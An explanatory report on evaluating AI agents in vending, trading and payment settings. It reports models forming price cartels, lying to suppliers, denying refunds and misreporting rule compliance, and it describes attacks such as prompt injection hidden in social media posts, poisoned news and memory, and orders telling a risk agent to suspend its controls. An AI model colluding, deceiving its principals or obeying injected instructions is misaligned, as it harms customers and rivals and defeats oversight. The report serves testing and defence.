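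Later models did not improve steadily. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models, and found no instance of the deception seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It also earned less. Deception returned with Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In the Arena, Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion. In the company's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 for Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 also had 12 runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

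Claude Opus 5 followed in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented competitors' quotes, broke 11 truces with rivals and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. GPT broke two truces and Kimi one. The refund total is hard to interpret without knowing how many customers had a good claim. Breaking a truce that held prices up harmed the rival who relied on it but may have helped customers. For the public, proposing the cartel is the more serious fault. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also did this, suggesting a minimum price and soon undercutting it.

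TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as its least deceptive recent model. Both findings could be right, because a model can have a low average rate of deception over many tests and still behave badly in one competitive setting. This is a reason to test an agent in the setting where it will work.

Cheating did not win in either of two reported Arena results. In the round of 24 July, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. Some coverage suggested otherwise by linking Opus 5's average of $11,182 to the contest with rivals, but TechFeed attributes that figure to the version in which each agent works alone. For an earlier Arena contest, Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. That description comes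 from Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes GPT-5.5, so it deserves some caution.

### Whether agents apply the rules they can recite

An agent can also break rules without any interest in cheating. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures this in a trading simulation. Each agent starts with $100,000 and makes three decisions a day for ten days. The prompt states the rules, which vary between five settings. In the one modelled on mainland China, agents may not bet on falling prices, trade more than 10% away from the previous day's close or sell shares they bought the same day. Prices jump by about 15% on day 4 and fall by about 15% on day 7, so that the price limits affect trading. Ordinary code checks each order and blocks any that break the rules or exceed the agent's resources.

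Luo and colleagues count a session without any orders as having no rejections. This makes the rejection rates of cautious agents look better, so the last column below shows each rate divided by the share of sessions in which the agent submitted at least one order.

| Model | Orders rejected | Sessions without an order | Orders rejected in sessions with orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | about 15% |
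| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | about 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | about 23% |

GPT-6 Astra has the lowest rate in the first column but not in the last. An agent that never trades can't break a trading rule, but it is also of little use to its principal. The comparison is still rough, especially for Kimi K3, which completed only 77% of its planned sessions.

Breaches were again more common under pressure. When the prompt described an aggressive trader instead of a conservative one, the rejection rate rose from 3.2% to 14.6% for GPT-6 Astra, from 9.2% to 13.7% for Claude Fable and from 9.0% to 28.8% for Kimi K3. The rate was also higher for all three models when agents were told to maximise profit. But the aggressive traders were more active, and agents in different conditions faced different prices, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the instructions.

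One older record, from DeepSeek V4 Pro, is more instructive than the averages. The previous close was $102.30, which put the upper limit at $112.53, and the price had reached $118.10. The code rejected the agent's order to sell all 900 of its shares at that price. The agent had written that the rise far exceeded the 10% limit, but also that the order complied with every rule.

An explanation like that can also mislead whoever checks the order. Luo and colleagues asked other models to audit 128 orders that the code had rejected. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of them when it saw only the rules, the portfolio and the order. It approved 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation, and 2 when it was then told to check each rule explicitly. The evidence for the other three auditors was inconclusive. Testers who use an LLM to grade breaches would do well to hide the agent's explanation from it,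 or at least to require a rule-by-rule check.

### Four causes that look the same from outside

A tester who sees only a blocked order or a low final balance cannot tell why the agent went wrong. The agent may not have known the rule, may have misread its mandate, or may have understood both and pursued the profit anyway. It may also have started well and drifted from its goal over a long run. These causes have different remedies, so it is worth rerunning the scenario with one change to find out which one applies.

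| Cause | Change to make | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the rule | State the rule plainly in the prompt | Breaches stop, even though they still pay |
| Misreading the mandate | Ask the agent to restate its task, then correct any error | The restatement is wrong, and correcting it stops the breaches |
| Pursuing profit despite the rule | Make the breach unprofitable or easy to detect | The agent knows the rule, and breaches fall as the reward falls |
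| Drifting from the goal | Give a fresh agent the same late situation without the history | The fresh agent complies where the long-running one did not |

Ignorance is the easiest explanation to rule out. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later failed to apply that rule and proposed price floors. The DeepSeek trader likewise knew the price limit. Its order broke a second rule, but that breach came from a flaw in the test, because the prompt didn't mention that the trader had bought 100 of the shares that day.

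To tell whether an agent is pursuing profit, a tester has to change the payoff. In Onyame and colleagues' runs, agents traded on the tip 45.4% of the time when the risk of detection was low and 22.1% when it was high. An agent that didn't know the law would have less reason to respond to that risk, although a warning about detection may also remind it that the trade is illegal. Shkolnikov found, however, that telling the model to maximise returns made it more inclined to conceal the tip even when concealment would forfeit the gains, by 3 percentage points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. A model pursuing profit would have become less inclined to conceal it. The model may instead have been acting out its idea of a greedy trader, though this comparison was exploratory.

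Drift is the cause testers are most likely to diagnose wrongly. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest Vending-Bench run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent gave up on its business, announced that it was closing and tried to contact the FBI because the $2 fee was still being charged to its account. According to the log, the agent had earlier misunderstood two things, though its behaviour looks like losing sight of its goal. It believed that its stock had arrived when it had not, and that ten days without sales meant failure, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. Backlund and Petersson also found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory would not necessarily have prevented them.

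Sometimes the agent does what it was told and the instruction is at fault. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, distinguishes models that fail to do what they were asked from models that were asked to do the wrong thing. Vending-Bench 2 scores agents only on their final bank balance, and every refund lowers it. Before blaming the model for withholding refunds, a tester could add an instruction to honour valid refund requests and rerun the simulated year.

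### Are these scenarios too contrived?

Critics object that the model is merely continuing the tester's story about a crooked trader. Shkolnikov argues more carefully that the 2023 experiment does not show that GPT-4 had any deceptive aim of its own, because the prompt supplied Alpha's role, its objective and the pressure on it. Shkolnikov also compared a prompt that gave models a motive for concealing the tip with one that also spelled out how to conceal it. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. A prompt that hints at the tactic could therefore produce much of the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

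This objection succeeds against claims about a model's inner character, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, because real trading agents also get their role, objective and pressure from a prompt. If an agent with an ordinary instruction to earn good returns trades on a tip and misleads its manager, the firm has broken the law wherever the idea came from. Shkolnikov accepts that deceptive behaviour can do harm without a deceptive motive.

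The objection applies more strongly to the percentages. In the insider-trading rerun, Llama-3.3-70B traded on the tip and hid the reason in 23.6% of runs, but in the simulated trading firm, traders running on the same model misreported their positions in fewer than 2% of decisions. An agent covering up an illegal trade has more to hide than one describing an ordinary position, and the scenarios differ in many other ways. Neither figure estimates how often the model would deceive a real employer. Agents that suspect a test may also behave differently, as the previous section discussed. Comparisons within one scenario, such as between ethical and ruthless instructions, are more reliable, especially if the difference remains when testers reword the prompt and make the temptation less obvious.

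## Testing a team of agents that pass work to one another

Many published trading systems split each decision among several agents with different roles, much as a trading firm splits it among staff. A second agent may catch the first one's mistake or repeat it with more confidence. Testers who score only the final trade cannot tell which happened, so they also need to record what the agents pass to one another.

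### How a team reaches a trade

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a decision about one company's shares goes through five stages. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, call it the most widely used academic design.

1. Four analyst agents work in parallel. One reads the company's accounts, one reads the news, one gauges the mood on social media and one calculates indicators from past prices. Each writes a short report.
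2. Two researcher agents read the reports and debate, one arguing for the investment and the other against it. A facilitator agent then records which side prevailed.
3. A trader agent decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and how much, and writes down its reasons.
4. Three risk agents (one bold, one neutral and one cautious) discuss the trader's plan and adjust it.
5. A fund manager agent approves the final version and carries it out.

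The agents hand over structured reports and talk freely only in the debates. Xiao and colleagues chose this format to avoid a "telephone effect", in which details disappear as a conversation gets longer. For example, "one broker raised its rating from sell to hold" might become "analysts have upgraded the stock" and then "the outlook is positive". A structured report can still lose these details if it has no fields for them.

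*FinCon* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a team with fewer handovers. According to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), a manager agent combines the analysts' findings and makes the trades itself. A risk control tracks the average loss in the worst cases during trading, and the manager revises its written beliefs about the market between trading periods. With fewer handovers, the team has fewer chances to lose information, but it depends more on the manager.

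### Voting, debate and shared memory

The simplest way to combine several opinions is a vote. Suppose three analysts each judge whether a share will rise, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, exactly two of them are wrong 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6% of the time, and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one analyst. If all three rely on the same source and err only when it does, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as one analyst.

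| Where the mistakes come from | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Each analyst errs independently | 10.4% |
| A shared source is wrong 10% of the time, and the rest of each analyst's mistakes are independent | 13.1% |
| A shared source causes every mistake | 20% |
| An attacker makes one analyst always wrong, and the other two err independently | 36% |

Adding two more analysts would lower the first figure to 5.8% but leave the third at 20%. Voting also discards the analysts' reasons. If one analyst has found signs of fraud in the accounts, its vote counts no more than that of a colleague who is vaguely optimistic.

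A debate keeps the agents' reasons, at least until the facilitator picks a winner. But a persuasive argument can beat a correct one, and agents may agree too readily. In *FinCom*, Yang and Zhou (2026) tried to prevent easy agreement by making each agent either criticise or commit to the reasoning before it. This improved accuracy and awareness of risk compared with a consensus-seeking team, both on a public benchmark and on 90 tasks of their own. However, another LLM graded the answers and may have favoured those that sounded more critical.

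Shared memory saves agents from repeating work, but it also keeps mistakes in use after their source is gone. Wang and Saxena inspected the code of seven published systems and found that four stored text for later use without checking it.

### How one false headline travels

Ren and colleagues follow an altered headline through a fictional trade. On day 1, the headline reports an upgrade of Nvidia's shares, and the agent saves the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. A loss on day 9 prompts a review. The day 5 order relied on the saved belief, so a reviewer who looks only at that day's news will not find the cause.

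In a team like TradingAgents, the headline could also seem better supported as it passes from agent to agent. The news analyst would mention it in a report, the researcher in favour of buying would quote the report, and the trader would cite the outcome of the debate. The risk agents would then see several documents that agree but all depend on one headline. This is the case in the shared-source row of the table, and the final document doesn't show it unless each agent records where its claims came from.

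A tester can measure the headline's effect by saving every message and rerunning the day 5 decision several times with the headline and the belief it created, and several times without them. Working backwards from a bad result to its cause is much harder. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time.

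### Which roles and structures are most exposed

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a simplified version of the TradingAgents team trading four large technology stocks and bitcoin. They used data from the first quarter of 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. They measured how often the attack produced the trade the attacker wanted, counting only days on which the team would not have made that trade anyway.

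| What the attacker did | Role affected | Success when pushing to sell | Success when pushing to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced a tenth of the news articles | News analyst | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Hid instructions in a tenth of the social media posts | Social media analyst | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Made one side of the debate argue for the attacker's trade | Researcher | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Reversed the agent's objective | Trader | 18.0% | 13.8% |
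| Told the agent to suspend its risk controls | Risk manager | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The hidden instructions are a form of prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it to make it obey someone other than its principal. Anyone who can publish online could attempt this or plant false news. The other three attacks require access to an agent's instructions or input inside the system. Na and colleagues therefore warn against reading the table as a ranking of roles. Their risk manager also had the final say on every trade, so an attacker who controlled it could ignore the other agents. The result is better evidence against having one agent both manage risk and make the final decision than against having a risk manager.

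How often an attack changed decisions was also a poor guide to the financial harm it caused. The attack on the risk manager cost an average of $43 per attempt on a $100,000 portfolio, less than the $60 for the attack on the debate. A typical successful attempt on the risk manager cost nothing because it left the portfolio's holdings unchanged.

Na and colleagues compared team structures by using the same three analysts in each and attacking one of them. The table shows the average success rate over three kinds of attack.

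| How the team combines three analysts' reports | GPT-4.1, push to sell | GPT-4.1, push to buy | Qwen3, push to sell | Qwen3, push to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 35.0% | 7.4% | 60.1% |
| Analysts revise after reading one another, then one agent decides | 4.4% | 29.1% | 15.7% | 70.5% |
| Each agent passes its work to the next | 13.2% | 48.1% | 10.3% | 65.0% |
| One agent weighs all the reports | 27.4% | 39.5% | 11.9% | 82.2% |

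No structure is safest in every column. Voting almost completely stopped attempts to make the GPT-4.1 team sell but was much weaker against attempts to make it buy. On 44.6% of the days in the buying test, at least one honest analyst already wanted to buy, so one manipulated vote could complete a majority. Attacking two of the three analysts through news or social media raised the success rate to 68.7%. The Qwen3 figures for buying are less reliable because that model bought so often that few days were left to test.

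The attacks also reduced the voting team's returns the most. Without an attack, the team beat holding the same assets by 12.3 percentage points, before trading costs. Planted news or posts removed almost all of that advantage. The team in which one agent weighed all the reports started with a 5.4-point advantage and kept 1.4 or 3.9 points of it, depending on the attack.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, tested a single agent with a long-term memory, so their results provide no evidence about roles. They used software that adapts false financial news according to what has worked before. Over 60 days of bitcoin trading, 69% of the items that the agent retrieved were false, and 16 of its 60 decisions differed from those in a clean run. The attack also altered part of the agent's instructions, and without that change, 14 decisions differed.

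Some of these decisions might have changed anyway, and a second attack-free run would show how many. When the agent also received a summary of past price patterns, 11 decisions changed instead of 16, but a difference of five could easily be due to chance. The agent earned 22.3% under attack and 23.5% without it. Three rival attacks changed fewer decisions and happened to raise the agent's return.

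### What 15 published systems lacked

Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic trading systems, most of them multi-agent designs, on nine measures. Four concern market stress: whether a system can foresee a crash, react quickly, contain losses and recover. The other five concern false information, overridden instructions, misuse of tools, tampering with memory, and harm to others by an agent under an attacker's control. Two experts gave each system no, partial or full credit on each measure, based on the paper describing it.

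No system received full credit for any part of handling market stress, and 39 of the 60 ratings in that group were no credit. On security, only 9 of 75 ratings were full credit, all for designs that lacked the feature an attacker would use. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for an LLM, and TradingAgents took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. No paper describes an agent that both records where news came from and looks for a second source before acting.

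A low rating only means the paper does not describe the control, so Wang and Saxena also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 audit the code of the seven systems that had released it. They ran the audit three times and checked disagreements between runs against the source. The code and paper ratings agreed in 39 of 63 cases. The code scored better in 21, often because the release could not send orders to a broker. It scored worse in three, all for QuantAgent, whose release lacked the risk agent and automatic loss limit described in its paper. None of the seven releases enforced a loss or position limit outside the LLM, and two ran LLM-written code without isolating it from the rest of the computer.

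Market rules already require such limits for conventional trading programs. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The European Union's RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them and to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once. Wang and Saxena found neither safeguard outside the LLM in any of the 15 designs. These rules apply to brokers and trading firms, not to researchers who build prototypes, so a US broker would still have to apply its own limits to an agent's orders. The danger is that a firm copies a published design and assumes that the design's "risk manager" enforces the required limits.

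The attack success rates in the study come from other researchers' tests of the underlying models, not from attacks on the 15 systems. Attempts to make GPT-4 ignore its safety rules succeeded 95% of the time. Prompt injection through material the model reads succeeded in 10.7% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks that adapt to the target succeeded more often, in 63.3% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Safeguards in a trading system might lower these rates.

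### How many agents crashed the simulated market

To estimate how much harm the missing controls could cause, Wang and Saxena asked three LLMs what they would do with 300 shares in 108 situations. Half of the situations included an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation. In those, GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the shares.

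The models also sold everything after reading the fake press release that briefly cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 2000. When shown a false tweet posted from a news agency's hacked account in 2013, Luna nearly always held its shares, usually noting that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, and in 96% when it used "the President" instead. Gemini had apparently memorized the hoax, which would not help it detect a new one.

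Up to 800 simulated agents then traded a single stock, priced at $100, at the rates measured for each model. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds. Wang and Saxena defined a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% within the simulated hour. Without agents, the fake headline lowered the price by only 0.1%. With agents following DeepSeek's choices, it caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever of the three models the agents followed.

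The speed of selling explains much of this. In the simulation, other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, should therefore keep the price about $2.50 below $100, and the simulated fall was 2.6%. Four hundred agents together hold the same number of shares but can sell them all in four minutes, or 500 a second, which should keep the price about $6.25 below $100. The simulated fall averaged 9.6% because the sales arrived in blocks of 300 and each share sold moved the price further as the market became more volatile.

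The threshold of 200 to 300 agents therefore applies only to this small market. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, though all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and make similar decisions. The threshold also depends on timing. When each agent decided on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%.

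Some of the damage occurred without an attacker. DeepSeek sometimes chose to sell after large falls, so its agents deepened falls that began elsewhere. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Condition | Fake headline | Steady sale of 120,000 shares | Crash the size of the 2010 flash crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
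| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agent stops trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| New orders freeze for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze worked in all three situations, but it also caused an unnecessary halt in about half of calm hours. A loss limit helped only if it stopped the agent from trading. When the limit instead triggered a sale of the agent's shares, 400 of 450 shocks set off a chain of sales like that of the twenty investors, and the price fell by more than half. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with the fake headline, because the price fell gradually enough to stay within the permitted range.

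Each simulated agent was a single LLM. Wang and Saxena argue that a team that passes its work to one final trader would respond the same way. In a smaller test, they gave two of the models a prompt that imitated a team, with analysts' summaries and a cautious risk manager. After bad news, DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. Neither test included a real debate, so a team that argued about the source might sell less often.

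### Whether a checking agent is worth its cost

The best evidence for adding agents comes from comparisons with a single agent. When Na and colleagues tried to trigger a purchase, their attacks on a single GPT-4.1 agent succeeded 70.2% of the time, more often than against any of the four teams. With Qwen3, attacks on the single agent succeeded 87.9% of the time, only slightly more often than against the weakest team.

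Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents in 260 configurations and gave both the same computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. The coordinator's checking seems to have been part of the reason. Across the tasks, teams of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams whose coordinator checked the work before combining it amplified them by a factor of 4.4.

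But teams did up to 70% worse than single agents on tasks where each step depends on the one before. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task. Models have improved a great deal since that study, so single agents probably now exceed this level on more tasks. The financial benchmark tests analysis, not trading, and an accurate analysis does not guarantee a profit after costs.

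Direct evidence on trading is weak. Xiao and colleagues tested TradingAgents over three months in early 2024 and reported returns of 23–27% on three stocks. They compared it with holding the stocks and with four simple trading rules, but not with a single LLM agent, so the test cannot show that using a team improved the returns. They acknowledged that the system's best Sharpe ratio, 8.21, was far above the range they had expected. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmarking study that criticised financial LLM research for relying on short test periods in rising markets. In the year-long reproduction mentioned earlier, trading costs alone halved the team's Sharpe ratio.

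Running the models costs money too. TradingAgents makes 11 model calls and more than 20 tool calls for each prediction. If a model call costs between 2 and 49 cents, as a decision did in Barton and colleagues' replay, the model calls for one decision on one stock cost between 22 cents and $5.39. One decision a day for 252 trading days would then cost between $55 and $1,358, or 0.6% to 13.6% of a $10,000 account. A fair test would give a single agent the same budget, for example by asking it the same question 11 times and taking the most common answer. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate between agents did not reliably beat this simpler method.

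A checking agent also needs information the others don't have. If it reads only the trader's explanation, it may repeat the trader's mistake, as happened when LLM auditors in the ReguSim study approved more forbidden orders after seeing the reasons for them. It should read the original news item and look for a second source. If it can reject orders but not place them, an attacker who gains control of it can do less damage. Checking a position limit is simple arithmetic, so ordinary code can do it faster and more cheaply than an LLM, and the wording of a headline can't affect the result.

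## Checking who an outside agent acts for and what it may do

A firm can inspect the agents in its own team, rerun them and change their instructions. It can do none of this with an agent that another person or firm sends to it. Suppose a hotel in Lisbon receives a booking request from the traveller's agent in the earlier example. The hotel sees only messages, so it needs answers to five questions before it accepts:

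1. Which agent is this, and is it the same one as last time?
2. Whom does it represent?
3. What has that person authorised it to do, up to what amount and until when?
4. If it received its authority from another agent, did that agent have the authority to give?
5. Who pays if the booking turns out to be wrong?

Payment systems designed for people address few of these. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which sets industry standards for signing in, says they offer limited support for delegating authority to software or recording what the user intended. The customer's bank has the same problem as the hotel. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), the bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

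### Why banks are locking agents out

Some agents log in to bank accounts with the customer's own username and password, so the bank cannot tell who is logging in. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that large US banks have found third-party agents logging in this way, usually with the customer's permission but against the bank's rules. One executive said their bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue.

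Mills's unnamed sources also described agents that seemed to act without instructions from the user, but Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The evidence that banks cannot identify agents is therefore stronger than the evidence that agents are acting on their own.

Several banks are restricting access by outside agents. Morgan Stanley has begun to block third-party agents. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi does not let these agents log in or make transactions, although customers can still give some outside providers read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan also said it would block agents.

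Banks also have a commercial reason to ban agents. According to Albu, US lenders told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. A customer who moved $10,000 from an account paying 0.5% to one paying 4% would earn an extra $350 a year. A complete ban protects this customer from a rogue agent, but it also helps the bank keep the deposit.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered such restrictions in November 2026. According to Business Quarter, it judged that agents still had a limited role in systemically important financial functions, and it called for safeguards to develop as agents receive more authority. PYMNTS reports in *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) that the FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. In its November guidance, the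 FCA tells firms to work out which of their agents' activities need authorisation. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA's main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale.

### One hotel booking through AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, lets users authorize an agent without sharing a password. The user signs digital documents that set out what the agent may do. AP2 calls these documents mandates. Here, "signed mandate" refers only to the document, which may not match what the user meant to authorize.

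AP2 has two types. A Checkout Mandate goes to the seller and covers what the user agrees to buy, while a Payment Mandate authorises the payment. Each can be open, which means that it sets limits before the agent has chosen anything, or closed, which means that it covers one final purchase. Since April 2026, users have been able to sign open mandates and leave the agent to finish the purchase. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, set out the steps, which would work like this for the traveller:

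1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One covers two nights in Lisbon at up to £150 a night, and the other covers a payment of up to £300 from the chosen card.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no LLM controls, shows the terms to the traveller. The traveller approves them, and the system signs the mandates with the traveller's own credential or with a key that the agent's provider holds. The mandates name the agent's public key, so a different agent cannot use them.
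3. The traveller leaves. The agent finds a room at £140 a night, and the hotel signs the details of the £280 booking.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this booking and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the hotel's signed details. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document.
5. A credential provider checks the Payment Mandates and issues a payment token. The hotel checks the Checkout Mandates against the booking it signed.
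6. The hotel's payment processor confirms that the token fits the booking and settles the payment. The hotel and the payment side issue receipts, which they keep with the mandates in case of a dispute.

| Record | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates, signed for the traveller | The traveller approved these limits for this agent | That the limits include everything the traveller wanted |
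| Booking details, signed by the hotel | The hotel offered this room at this price | That the room is as described or good value |
| Closed mandates, signed by the agent | The authorised agent's key approved this booking | Why the agent chose it, or whether someone misled the agent |
| Receipts | The hotel and the payment side accepted the transaction | That the room will be available on the night |

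The official description of AP2 presents proof of the user's intent as a direct answer to the risk that an agent makes a mistake or invents something. This is fairly convincing when the user approves the final £280 booking, but less so when the user signs only the limits. If the agent leaves "near the conference centre" out of its draft and the traveller doesn't notice, it can book a room an hour away and every signature will still be valid. A misleading listing could also lead the agent to pay £149 a night when a similar room costs £110, so the traveller would lose £78 over two nights without any check failing.

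Aviv and colleagues also conclude that AP2 protects a transaction's details after signing, but not the listings, messages and tool results that shaped them beforehand. They catalogue 48 threats and rate eight as high-risk in at least one of five ways to deploy AP2. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight, but on a test system they built themselves because they found no complete public deployment. The demonstrations therefore show that these attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a real service. They also assume that developers implement AP2's cryptography correctly, which real services may not always do.

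AP2 only partly solves the bank's problem. PayPal explains that the Payment Mandate shows card issuers and networks that an agent took part and whether the user was present. But the closed Payment Mandate identifies the booking by its hash, which doesn't reveal the room, dates or location. In a dispute, the bank would probably still need the hotel's records.

### Passing authority from one agent to another

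Another difficulty arises when an agent hands part of its job to other agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes owning an agent from delegating authority to it. In its example, Alice is the accountable owner of an agent and gives it a signed credential to trade up to $50,000 for a fixed period. Only that agent can use the credential, and Alice remains its accountable owner after the credential expires.

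Suppose Alice's agent may trade up to $50,000 and authorises two other agents to trade up to $30,000 each. Each amount is below Alice's limit, so a counterparty that looks at either credential alone will see nothing wrong, but together the two agents can exceed the limit by $10,000. A sound check traces the authority back to Alice and confirms that no agent passed on more authority than it had, or passed it on for a longer period, and that nobody has since withdrawn it. The check also requires an up-to-date record of combined spending, because a signature on one trade doesn't show how much was spent on others. The same problem can arise with a single agent under AP2, where repeated purchases under an open mandate must stay within the mandate's total budget.

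In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation transfers responsibility as well as authority, so both sides need to know the limits of their roles and who is accountable for the result. They propose matching controls to the task. An agent can correct a draft email but may be unable to undo a trade, so they want stricter "liability firebreaks" for irreversible actions, which would stop responsibility from simply passing down the delegation chain.

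Tomašev and colleagues also warn about what management researchers call a zone of indifference, the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking. Suppose the traveller asks for a good-value room, the first agent asks a second for a cheap one, and the second asks a third for the cheapest in Lisbon. The third books a non-refundable bed far from the conference. Each agent has obeyed a harmless-looking request and stayed within its spending limit. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise ambiguous requests, and then to question them or ask a person.

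The proposal could take up a lot of human time, a problem the paper partly acknowledges when it discusses how many agents one person can supervise. If 200 agents each ask one question an hour and each answer takes two minutes, answering them takes 400 minutes of human time an hour, or the full attention of about seven people. The paper also recommends a steeper "authority gradient", or a larger gap in authority between the two sides, for irreversible tasks. But it cites research from aviation and medicine in which large gaps discouraged juniors from raising concerns, and suggests that LLM agents may have the same reluctance. The framework is conceptual, so testers would have to find out whether a steeper gradient does more good than harm.

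### Six reasons to trust an unfamiliar agent

Signed authority is only one kind of evidence. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six bases for trust between agents. The table applies them to the hotel.

| Basis for trust | What the hotel might rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | The agent's profile says that it books rooms for a travel company | Nobody has checked the profile, and an LLM may overstate its abilities |
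| Third-party claim | A certifier has signed a credential confirming the company's identity | The certifier may be careless, or the credential may be out of date |
| Cryptographic proof | A signature links this booking to the agent's key | It can show that a step took place, but not that the step was sensible |
| Money at stake | The company loses a deposit if its agent breaks the deal | Someone must detect the breach, and cheating may be worth more than the deposit |
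| Reputation | Other hotels have rated the agent highly | Ratings may come from fake identities or paid reviewers |
| Technical constraint | The agent's payment token cannot exceed £300 | The agent can still choose badly within the limit |

Reputation is especially easy to distort when new identities are free. If an agent has ten honest ratings that average 3 out of 5, and its operator adds 40 fake customers who each give it 5, the average rises to 4.6. An operator can also abandon a bad record and return under a new name, or build up trust in small deals before cheating in a large one. Counting only ratings from paying customers would make fakes more expensive, but it would not stop an operator from paying real customers for praise. Giving newcomers less weight would also help, but it would disadvantage the honest ones.

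Even honest ratings describe only an agent's past behavior, and an operator can replace the underlying model overnight while keeping the agent's name and score. Hu and Rong recommend a new probation period after a major update.

The less likely cheating is to be detected, the larger the deposit has to be. Suppose an operator can gain £300 by cheating and keeps it even if caught. If hotels catch half of such cases, a £500 deposit has an expected cost of only £250, and the deposit would have to exceed £600 to make cheating unprofitable. Hu and Rong suggest that repeated penalties could also encourage safer behaviour from LLM agents. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that penalties fall on the people and institutions around an AI system and not on the process that chose the action, which is a reason to doubt that suggestion. A lost deposit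 will improve the agent only if it leads someone to change it.

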